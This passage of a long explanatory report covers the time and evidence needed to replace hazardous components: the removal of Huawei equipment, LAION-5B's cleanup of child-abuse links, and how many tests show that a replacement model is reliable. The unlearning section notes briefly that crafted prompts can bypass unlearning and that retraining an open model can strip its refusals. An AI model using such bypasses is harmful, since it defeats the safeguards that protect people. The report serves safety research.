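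Nobody has published a breakdown of the 220 days by cause. The memo dates account for the slow start and, judging by GenAI.mil, accreditation could have taken up most of the rest. The effect of reluctance is harder to judge, because outsiders can't easily tell a team that is waiting for approval from one that is stalling.

### Huawei and ZTE equipment

The removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment shows how long a ban can take to carry out even when the replacement already works. In 2019 and 2020, American lawmakers worried that China could use the two companies' equipment for espionage, which the companies deny. The resulting law, which the US telecom regulator (the FCC) dates to 12 March 2020, set up a fund to reimburse smaller carriers for removing and replacing the equipment.

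A lack of money was the first obstacle. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion. The FCC could cover only about 39.5% of each carrier's approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*. In December 2024 Congress allowed the FCC to borrow the missing $3.08 billion. Carriers began receiving it on 8 May 2025, more than five years after the law, and most then had one year to finish.

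Most projects missed that deadline. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) shows that by mid-June carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, or 42%. Only 12 had finished the final paperwork. The FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, roughly 30% of the original cost estimates.

Other shortages became apparent once the carriers had full funding. In their latest updates, about 35% reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. They mentioned long delivery times, higher prices and more competition for the same equipment, as one would expect when dozens of carriers receive money on the same day. Labour shortages and bad weather each affected about 15%, and permits about 11%.

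Some obstacles were local. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) mentions a carrier that had to relocate a migratory bird's nest from a pole. Another carrier, in Alaska, had no road to its sites, so it brought materials by barge and then by helicopter.

When the FCC granted those 26 extensions in May 2026, it said it expected no more to be necessary. But it granted further extensions over the summer and four more in September, one of them until March 2027, according to Neenan's *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (2026). It approved another 14 in October, according to Mathur-Ashton's *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions* (2026). One larger participant, Level 3 Communications, has until May 2027 because the FCC first rejected its applications for lack of money. The programme will therefore run for at least seven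 years.

Even a completed removal can be hard to prove. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* describes a carrier that could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment and paid $11,000 to settle. Another carrier faces a proposed $14,000 penalty for refusing to let inspectors in. Software removal can also be hard to prove, because a deleted program leaves nothing to inspect and a copy may survive elsewhere.

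### Chinese models that companies run themselves

In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees warned that American companies might have to carry out a similar removal in AI. In their report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, they predicted that removing the models later would take years.

The Pentagon's experience only partly supports that forecast. It removed a model from most of its systems in about seven months, in wartime and with reluctant staff. But it had a single supplier to look for, a central order, and several rival suppliers eager to take over. A ban on Chinese models would apply to many separate companies, some of which may not know which model is in the software they buy.

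Unlike a rented model, an open-weight model has no provider that can switch it off for everybody at once. Each company would have to find and delete its own copies, including any versions it had trained further. This work would not involve the towers, permits and shipping that have slowed the removal of Huawei's equipment. If it took years, the more likely causes would be incomplete inventories and, as with the Huawei programme before 2025, a government order without enough funding.

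## How long does it take to replace risky training data?

LAION, a German non-profit, took 255 days to clean and reissue LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators that contained links to photographs of child abuse. The new dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old one. In August 2026, more than two and a half years after the discovery of the links, anyone could still download copies of one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

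Replacing risky training data therefore involves two periods of time. The first ends when a safer dataset has replaced the old one. The second is different for each model trained on the old data, and ends only when somebody retrains, repairs or withdraws that model. Deleting an example from the dataset doesn't undo its effect on a model's weights, and a model can reproduce some examples almost exactly. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers got Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen to produce near-copies of their training images.

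### Cleaning LAION-5B

LAION-5B lists the web addresses of more than five billion images, with a caption for each, and developers download the images themselves. LAION took the addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and filtered them with software. There were early signs that LAION's filters let a lot through. In October 2021, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe) reported pornography and images of rape in LAION-400M, a smaller dataset that LAION had just released.

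On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B had 1,008 working links to images that showed or probably showed child abuse. The observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that his team compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, without looking at the images themselves. LAION (2023) announced the same day that it was taking its datasets offline until it had made sure they were safe.

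LAION cleaned the dataset with a similar technique that compares hashes, which are short codes that software computes from files. Identical files give the same hash, but nobody can rebuild a picture from it. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a dataset's owner can compare those lists with the hashes of its own images and delete the matches without opening any illegal files. LAION happened to have the hashes it needed because it had computed them in early 2023 to detect attackers who replace the image at a listed address with a malicious one. Without them, it would have had to download the images again, including the illegal ones.

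LAION (2024) published a dated log of the work.

| Date in 2024 | Days after withdrawal | Step | Matching links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | 65 | 1.5 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain | 11 |
| 20 March | 92 | 14 million hashes from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 1,129 |
| 26 March | 98 | A longer list from the Internet Watch Foundation | 18, including the first 11 |
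| 24 April | 127 | 3,114 hashes from Thiel | 1,714 |
| 30 August | 255 | LAION releases the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B | 2,236 in total, because the lists overlapped |

Gathering the lists took about half of the 255 days, and none arrived in the first nine weeks. The log has less detail about the other half, when LAION removed links to private information about children that Human Rights Watch had reported. LAION complains that it heard about the Stanford report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the links for weeks or months. With an earlier warning, LAION would have taken the dataset offline sooner, but the cleaning might not have been any faster.

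LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead by then. The limit covers only images its partners already knew about. It also excludes altered copies, because the hashes LAION used change completely if someone resizes a picture or saves it again. Thiel's short list produced more matches than the 14 million Canadian hashes, probably because he had searched this particular dataset with tools that can recognise altered copies.

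LAION also added a wider filter to catch images that weren't on any list. Its software had scored each image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and nearly all the confirmed matches scored above 0.99. LAION removed every entry that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in its text, about 65 million in total. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out 176 million entries, including most sexual images. Re-LAION-5B still has about 5.5 billion entries.

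The wider filter also lets people who hold copies of the old dataset, or datasets built from it, remove the illegal links without a list of all 2,236, which would have been a directory of child abuse images. They can instead compare their copy with Re-LAION-5B and delete every entry that the new version lacks. The comparison turns up tens of millions of entries, almost all harmless, so it doesn't reveal which ones are illegal. Holders need only a computer and the new dataset's index, but they have to know about the problem and choose to clean their copies.

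### Old copies of withdrawn datasets

Earlier withdrawals suggest that many people who already have a risky dataset will keep using it. Microsoft deleted MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face photographs gathered without consent, from its website in the first half of 2019. Less than two months later, someone had put it on a file-sharing site (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, 2022). Researchers went on to use its data hundreds of times in published papers, according to a count that Luccioni and colleagues take from *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021). *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites 21 GitHub projects that still relied on MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal.

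Many people use a dataset only through versions that others have derived from it. DukeMTMC, a dataset of people filmed at Duke University, appeared in more than 135 papers after its creators withdrew it in 2019, according to *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020). Of those papers, 116 used datasets that other people had derived from it. A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned subset of MS-Celeb-1M as training data for a 2019 competition. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), a study of what happens to people whose faces end up in such datasets, used that subset in its experiments.

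Poor communication explains some of this. Luccioni and colleagues compared six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or cut back, and only the creators of one, Tiny Images, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Microsoft, the creator of another, said only that its "research challenge is over". LAION explained the danger, told people to delete or clean their copies and eventually supplied a replacement, so its old dataset may disappear faster than those six did.

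Publishing a safer replacement doesn't guarantee that people will stop using the original. A dataset of German bank customers, used to test software that predicts credit risk, has wrong or mixed-up descriptions for eight of its variables. A statistician published a corrected version in 2019, but Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* that the faulty original has nonetheless been widely used. The correction appeared as a separate dataset under a new name, so people who looked up the old name could easily miss it.

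Corrections get lost in text data as well. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for 38,422 retracted scientific papers in peS2o, a collection of academic papers for training language models, and found about a third of them. In a checked sample of those, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. A model trained on this text would learn these papers' findings without any sign that journals had retracted them.

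### What happened to the models

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on subsets of LAION-5B. The Stanford report had identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images. Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, until 29 August 2024, when Runway ML, the company that had published it there, took it down. LAION released its cleaned dataset the next day. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, a researcher had asked Runway a few days before the removal why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of work it no longer maintained and did not mention the abuse images. Thiel was calling for all such "tainted models" to be withdrawn.

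Runway's decision closed only one download page. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) still reported more than 3 million downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 a month on Hugging Face. The number of users is probably much smaller, since automated systems can download the same model repeatedly, but people had not abandoned the model.

Copies remained on the site in 2026. One, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, was online in June, with a note that the file is "hash-identical" to Runway's. Comfy-Org says it keeps the model for technical reasons, such as testing software that has to work with old models. Another copy was online in August. These pages show that people can still host the model openly, but not how many people still use it.

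Hosting sites could block such copies, and some already refuse uploads whose hashes match those of models known to be built for making abuse images. Hash matching only catches exact copies, though, and Comfy-Org's page also offers the model in a more compact number format, which has a different hash. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that, beyond Stable Diffusion 1.5, many older models whose makers didn't filter abuse images out of the training data are still easy to get. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can no longer see what they do with it.

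Other models then inherit the problem. Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 11,000 variants of Stable Diffusion, across all its versions, on two sites, not counting those that few people had downloaded. Tracing these descendants is slow. Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, investigated PLIP, a model for analysing pathology images whose developers had used 32,000 images from LAION-5B. They found four published medical models that depended on PLIP. They spent at least two hours checking each descendant and more than 60 on the whole search, because they had to read papers and documentation that followed no common format.

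The risk they were tracing was real but small. If those 32,000 images had been a random sample of LAION-5B, the chance that they included any of the 2,236 suspect links would have been about 1%. It was presumably lower because the images were chosen to train a pathology model. With better records, someone could have ruled out most of these models in minutes.

For many newer models, outsiders can't begin such a search. Stability AI named LAION as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but its description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 mentions only "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data, as Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) note in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. They suggest that developers may have become secretive because of the scrutiny LAION received. They also report that researchers still widely use LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION-5B, but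 don't say whether those researchers have switched to a cleaned copy.

### Removing the data's influence from a model

The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the harmful data. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this the gold standard but warn that it can be prohibitively slow and expensive. For an older model the cost is fairly modest. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* gives 150,000 processor-hours for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, on 256 processors. That is about 24 days of continuous work, a tenth of the time LAION took to clean the data, and would cost $300,000 at an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour.

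Computing time was therefore not the main obstacle for this model, though it could be for today's much larger ones. Somebody has to decide to retrain, and Kale and colleagues point out that the person who discovers the problem often can't make the original developer do it. Runway had stopped maintaining its model. The people who had built thousands of variants would also have had to rebuild them on the new version, as customers with fine-tuned language models have to when a provider retires the base model.

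Retraining on clean data might not remove the dangerous ability either. Image generators can combine things that appear only separately in their training data, so a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two. Kale and colleagues tested this kind of combination with harmless stand-ins, training models on pictures of blonde people and, separately, on pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then draw blonde people in glasses, although no training picture showed both. In a similar experiment by another team, models could still draw children wearing glasses after the researchers had removed 94% of the images of children.

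Removing the 2,236 links to abuse images stops developers from using pictures of real victims, which is reason enough to do it, but removing the 176 million entries that include most of the sexual images is more likely to limit what a new model can produce. Nobody yet knows how complete such a filter has to be. Kale and colleagues treat it as an open question whether removing even 99.9% of the harmful material would be enough.

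A cheaper approach is to leave the old weights mostly as they are and train the model a little further so that it refuses harmful requests. This can work when the provider keeps control of the model, but anyone with a copy of an open model can easily undo the change by training it again.

Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the effect of retraining with less work. Most methods for image generators start from a written description of the unwanted concept and adjust the weights until the model stops producing it. According to Kale and colleagues, carefully chosen prompts can still get around these methods, which make it only probable that the knowledge is gone. They argue that child abuse images call for exact unlearning, which guarantees that the images have no effect on what the model produces.

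Developers can get such a guarantee with less computation if they divide the data into parts before training, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' answers. When someone asks them to remove an example, they retrain only the model that learned from it. This works well for a single deletion, but it would have helped little with LAION-5B. If a developer had split that dataset into 100 random parts, each would have contained about 22 of the 2,236 links, and all 100 models would have needed retraining.

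Kale and colleagues set a very high standard, and several of them work for Thorn, an organisation that fights child sexual abuse. For a lesser hazard, such as an outdated fact, a method that works most of the time may be good enough. But for abuse images, even a method that met their standard would be hard to qualify. US law forbids developers and researchers from generating such images, so they can't test a repaired model by prompting it for one. They use stand-ins or skip the test. The police can legally run the test but often lack the money or expertise. It might therefore take years to prove that a repaired model is safe.

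### When the replacement data has problems too

Developers who wanted an alternative to LAION-5B could turn to DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions released in April 2023. Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in it, and estimate that it includes at least 136,000 images of people's CVs. Anyone who switched to it for safety would have made a regrettable substitution, replacing one hazardous part with another.

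CommonPool's creators had tried to protect people's privacy by making the download software blur every face it detects, unless the user turns that off. But in their own tests the detector missed about one face in ten, and Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 100 million real faces in the dataset escape the blurring. People can ask for their own information to be removed, but they first have to find out that it is there.

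CommonPool and LAION's dataset overlap substantially because both come from Common Crawl, so a developer who switches from one to the other is likely to encounter some of the same hazards. Many developers have accepted that risk or don't know about it. CommonPool and its smaller companion datasets had 2.2 million downloads by the time of the audit. Half a million of those were in October 2024, two months after LAION released its cleaned version.

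Choosing data by its source instead of filtering the whole web avoids some of these problems, but it leaves less to train on. The best-known attempt for text is the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain writing that Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released in 2025. They trained two language models on it, each with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with a similar amount of computing. The Llama models date from 2023, so a developer replacing a leading model of 2025 would have had to accept a weaker one. An open licence allows developers to use a text, but the text can still contain private information or mistakes.

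## How much testing shows that a replacement is reliable?

A replacement has to work about 30,000 times in a row before a tester can say, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. A busy chatbot handles 30,000 conversations in a few hours, but a person who reads one a minute needs 500 hours to check them. Aircraft software has to meet much lower failure rates, so just running enough tests would take too long to be practical.

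### The zero-failure rule

If a component fails with probability *p* on each use, and one use has no bearing on the next, the chance that it gets through *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants to rule out a failure rate of *p* or more needs enough clean uses that such a bad component would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

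The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A limit of 1 in 100 requires 299 clean uses, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956.

A component that only just meets the limit will almost always fail this test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of passing, and at a tenth of the limit the chance is 74%. A component passes 95% of the time only if its failure rate is about a sixtieth of the limit. A strict test can therefore lengthen the search by rejecting good candidates, which lowers *q*, the chance that a candidate passes in the model of repeated attempts. If the tester decides in advance to accept up to one failure in a longer run of about 4.7/*p* uses, the chance of passing at half the limit rises from 22% to 31%.

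If the team repairs the component after a failure, the count starts again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the software for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair.

The rule also holds only if the test cases resemble real use. A clean record on easy questions is weak evidence of reliability on hard ones, and the cargo-hold fire tests needed a new scenario when lithium batteries became common. Repeating a question also doesn't test the model on a new one. Xu and Wu collected 45,000 answers from each model they studied, but to only 900 questions, so those answers can't be treated as 45,000 independent trials of what users might ask.

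### Grading 300,000 chats

Verint's question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month, so a failure that occurs once in 100,000 chats would happen about 53 times a month. To show that a new model fails less often than that, Verint would need about 300,000 chats without a failure. The service handles that many in under two days, but grading them at one a minute would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

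Verint's test was much smaller, with 200 questions from a public collection and 51 of the company's own in the main analysis. Even if a model had answered all 251 correctly, the result would only have shown that its failure rate was below about 1.2%. The test was large enough to separate models whose accuracy differed by many percentage points, but a dangerous answer that comes up once in 1,000 chats would probably not have appeared.

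Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did most of the grading by comparing each answer with the source documents. To measure its accuracy, three people judged a sample of answers without seeing its grades. Casey and colleagues estimate that, on Verint's own questions, the model accepted 90.5% of correct answers (its true positive rate) and 37.5% of wrong ones (its false positive rate).

Simple algebra can correct for such a grader. If *c* is the true share of correct answers, the share that the grader accepts is

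observed rate = true positive rate × *c* + false positive rate × (1 − *c*)

and solving for *c* gives

*c* = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If the grader accepts 85% of a model's answers, the true share of correct answers is (0.85 − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375), or about 90%. This correction depends on how accurate the two rates are, and the people in Verint's sample had found only 14 wrong answers to its own questions. The false positive rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 58%, which would put the true share between 92% and 83%.

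Casey and colleagues use a different correction, which assumes that every answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before grading. When the grader accepted 81.9% of one model's answers, they estimated that 60.8% were correct, while the formula above gives about 84%. Under their method, a model would score only about 71% even if the grader accepted all of its answers. Both corrections rank the models in the same order, but the gaps between models are less than a third as large under theirs as under the formula. The differences that Verint reports are therefore probably too small, though the order should hold.

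An imperfect grader can still save a lot of work if people read only the answers it rejects. Verint's grader would miss 37.5% of the failures, so the number of chats has to rise from 300,000 to 480,000. It would also reject 9.5% of the correct answers, leaving people with about 45,600 to read, which takes 760 hours instead of 5,000. But the calculation assumes that the grader catches rare, dangerous mistakes as often as ordinary ones, and a team can't check this without many examples of dangerous mistakes. Verint had a mild form of this problem when it dropped a third set of 200 questions because the models made too few errors on it to calibrate the grader.

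Human graders make mistakes too. One of Verint's graders approved an answer telling a pensioner's wife that a cap on benefits didn't affect her, although the source said it might.

### Comparison with the old part

Verint compared each candidate with the old model instead of trying to prove that the new model stayed below a fixed failure rate. Its six steps began with vetting, a format check, the comparison itself, and the removal of candidates that did worse than the old model. In the fifth step, the team checked the style of the remaining candidates, tried to fix problems by changing the prompt, and tested again. In the sixth, it chose the cheapest and best combination that covered every region and type of input.

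The fifth step removed Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on, because the share of badly styled answers to Verint's own questions rose from 2.1% to 7.5%. Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode off became the main replacement, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite took over the work that needs file processing.

Comparing a replacement with the old model is easier than testing it in absolute terms, because the old model provides the standard and both models can answer the same questions. Detecting a small difference still takes more data than Verint had. Narrowing Nova Lite's margin of error from 5–6 percentage points to 1 would take a better-calibrated grader and about 30 times as many questions.

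Comparing the replacement with the old model can also set the wrong standard. Verint's old model was merely being retired. If a team replaces a chatbot because it gives dangerous medical advice, a new one that gives the same advice equally often would pass Verint's fourth step, because it is "no worse than the old model". The team needs a fixed limit on how often the new chatbot gives dangerous advice, and can use the comparison for everything else.

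A single failure rate may hide a change in the kind of failure. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an alarm system, which can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Its effect on safety also depends on how its operators have been trained, so a new alarm is easy to assess only if it mimics the old one almost perfectly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine records that don't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. In their example, a monitor decides whether a self-driving car should abandon a planned manoeuvre. In 50,000 decisions it raises two false alarms and misses two dangers. A log that records only the number of failures would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. They find that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor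 tries to use them cautiously.

### Negative flips

A better average can also conceal negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of the old model's successes. If the old model is right 90% of the time, and the new one loses 5% of those successes but fixes 70% of the old failures, its accuracy is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 92.5%

Average accuracy has risen by 2.5 points, but 4.5% of all cases have got worse.

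In an August 2026 study, Xu and Wu measured this for three upgrades between OpenAI models, one of them directly from the oldest to the newest. In the table, "reliably" describes a difference of at least 20 points over 50 runs that is larger than chance would explain.

| Upgrade | Subject | Change in average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
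| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, some items got better and others got worse. Where the average rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of items became reliably worse. To check that these changes weren't due to chance, Xu and Wu shuffled the labels showing which model gave which answer, repeated the analysis 1,000 times, and found no false changes.

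Most teams would run each question once, which is a poor way to find such losses. Xu and Wu simulated this by drawing one answer per model for each question. Only 87 of the 202 reliable declines across the nine comparisons appeared as a change from right to wrong. There were also 88 other changes from right to wrong, on questions where the 50 runs had found no reliable decline. A team that investigated every such change would waste about half its effort and still miss more than half of the reliable declines.

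Whether a flip matters depends on who or what receives the answer. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. A human reader would hardly notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

Replacing other parts of an AI system also causes negative flips. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced BM25, a standard keyword-search method that finds documents for a language model to read, with three newer search models. All three found relevant documents for more questions than BM25 did. But when the system looked only at the top result, they failed on between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions that BM25 had handled successfully. These losses shrank when the system retrieved more documents. With ten results per question,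 one of the new models raised the number of successes on a set of 3,452 questions from 1,600 to 2,959, but failed on 63 questions that BM25 had handled successfully. Merging its results with BM25's cut those losses to 12, but also cut the net gain from 1,359 questions to 997.

Teams would benefit from knowing in advance which cases are likely to flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested possible warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model or a large shift in the probabilities that the two versions assign to an answer. Low confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while probability shifts helped more often with code and harder mathematics. No sign was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single sign. The evidence comes from fairly small open models,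 and some of the programming tests contained only 10 to 17 flips. Using these signs also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which most customers of rented models don't have.

A team that can predict flips could send the risky cases back to the old model. Like merging the search results, this keeps the old component running, so it doesn't remove the hazard if that component is the source.

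### Failure rates too low to test

For the most critical aircraft systems, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But testing can't show that a system meets the requirement. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy of the system, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

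Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record allows one to predict. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive

chance of *t* more hours without failure = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

where *t*₀ is the number of hours the system has already run without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

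Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that average in testing time, and reaching an average of 1,054 units took 70 times the higher average.

Engineers have also tried running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote. If each of three programs failed once in a million uses, and their failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle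 correctly. A language model used to catch another's mistakes will probably share some of its failures too.

### Evidence from outside the test

Assessors may already have reasons to trust a new component before they test it, such as a proven design or the same team's earlier successes. This evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it has to be very strong. If a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and testers can run it for only 1,000 hours, they essentially have to believe it meets the requirement before they begin. A good track record also adds less than people tend to think. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, an assessor who began with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a team that has made three model changes, all successful, this gives the fourth an 80% chance of success.

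The old component's record looks like better evidence, and US regulators let some medical devices onto the market on the ground that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how far this reasoning can go. Let *p*ₐ be the old system's known failure rate and *c* the assessor's confidence that the new one is no worse. Before any testing of the new system, its expected failure rate could be as high as

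1 − *c*(1 − *p*ₐ)

If the old system fails once in 10,000 uses and the assessor is 95% confident that the new one is better, the new system's chance of failure per use could be as high as about 5%, or 500 times the old rate. This bound is so high because it assumes the new system fails every time if it isn't better, which a few tests would rule out. Still, a small doubt about whether the replacement is better can outweigh the old part's long record.

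Littlewood and colleagues find that even when an assessor is certain the new system is better, using the old system's likely failure rates as the starting point for testing it gives results that are too optimistic. In a hypothetical case, an assessor thinks the old system is equally likely to fail once in a million uses or once in ten. The new system is known to be at least as good, and the assessor thinks it is equally likely to fail once in a million uses or once in 1,000. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure, so after a clean test of that length the assessor should still give the higher failure rate a probability of 27%. An assessor who had started with the old system's two rates would be almost certain, after the same test, that the new system fails only once in a million uses.

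Experience can carry over from one setting to another, within limits. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new area. Completing 200 clean scenarios in the new area gives 84% confidence in the vehicle. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises this to about 90%, but further scenarios from the old area make little difference.

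Another reply is that computers can now simulate enormous numbers of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this, but observe that it leaves doubt about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. Verint's grader raises the second doubt. They also reject the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that no software can be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify reliability in some useful cases, though probably not in all.

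Butler and Finelli's own figures allow for such exceptions. If a system acts only once a day and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing could show that it meets the aircraft standard. If it acts only once a month, 16 days would be enough. Both estimates assume that someone can tell immediately whether each result is right.

### Shadow running

Shadow running means giving the new component a copy of every real request while the old one continues to handle the requests. The system records the new component's answers but doesn't use them, so no user depends on an unproven one. Testers get real cases in their real proportions, including ones nobody would have thought to write.

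It can also reduce the amount of grading. If the old and new models gave materially different answers in 5% of Verint's 300,000 chats, people could read those 15,000 pairs in about 250 hours. They would find most of the cases where only the new model was wrong, provided the comparison software recognised material differences. They would miss the mistakes that both models made. These shared mistakes matter most when the old model is hazardous, so testers also need to search the matching answers for the known danger and read a random sample of the rest.

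In a shadow test, nobody acts on the new component's answers, so testers don't see what those answers would lead to. In a chat, the user's second message responds to the old model, so the test is realistic only for the new model's first reply. If an agent sends emails or places orders, the old and new versions can't both do so for the same task, so the new one has to stop before acting or use simulated tools.

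Self-driving cars have a similar problem. Recordings made afterwards can show whether a safety monitor was right to let a manoeuvre go ahead, but when the monitor makes the car brake, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how assessors then use data from before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it, sometimes including how other drivers would have reacted. The result depends on the quality of the simulation.

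Shadow running also keeps the hazardous component in full use while testers gather evidence, so a longer trial exposes more people to it. Ordinary software teams can ignore this drawback.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the new component takes over a small share of the real work, and the team increases the share if nothing goes wrong. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses this idea to answer the objection that aircraft can't be tested enough. Flight tests might cover about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million. But when an aircraft type enters service, regulators only need to be confident about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

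Expanding use in stages is slow when there is no evidence beyond the component's failure-free record. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a stage with a 90% chance of passing without failure can be only a ninth as long as the whole record so far. Going from 1,000 failure-free uses to a million would take 66 such stages, and the chance of getting through all of them is only 0.1%, the same as without any stages. The stages don't make the component more reliable, but if it fails, it is likely to do so while few people are exposed and the team can still withdraw it.

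For a chatbot, the early stages can be short. If Verint gave a new model 1% of its traffic, it would handle about 1,770 chats a day. If the model failed once in 100 chats, the first failure would probably appear within a few hours. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 29,956 chats without a failure, or about 17 days. Someone would still have to check those chats, and some harms appear only much later, such as when a customer acts on bad advice weeks after receiving it.

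Staged release works only if the team can return to the old component. A customer who rents a language model can divide its traffic between the old and new models only until the provider shuts the old one down, so every stage has to fit within the notice period. If the provider redirects requests to a newer model on the shutdown date, a customer who has done nothing will have all its traffic switched at once.

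## What must a changed AI component pass in medicine and on the road?

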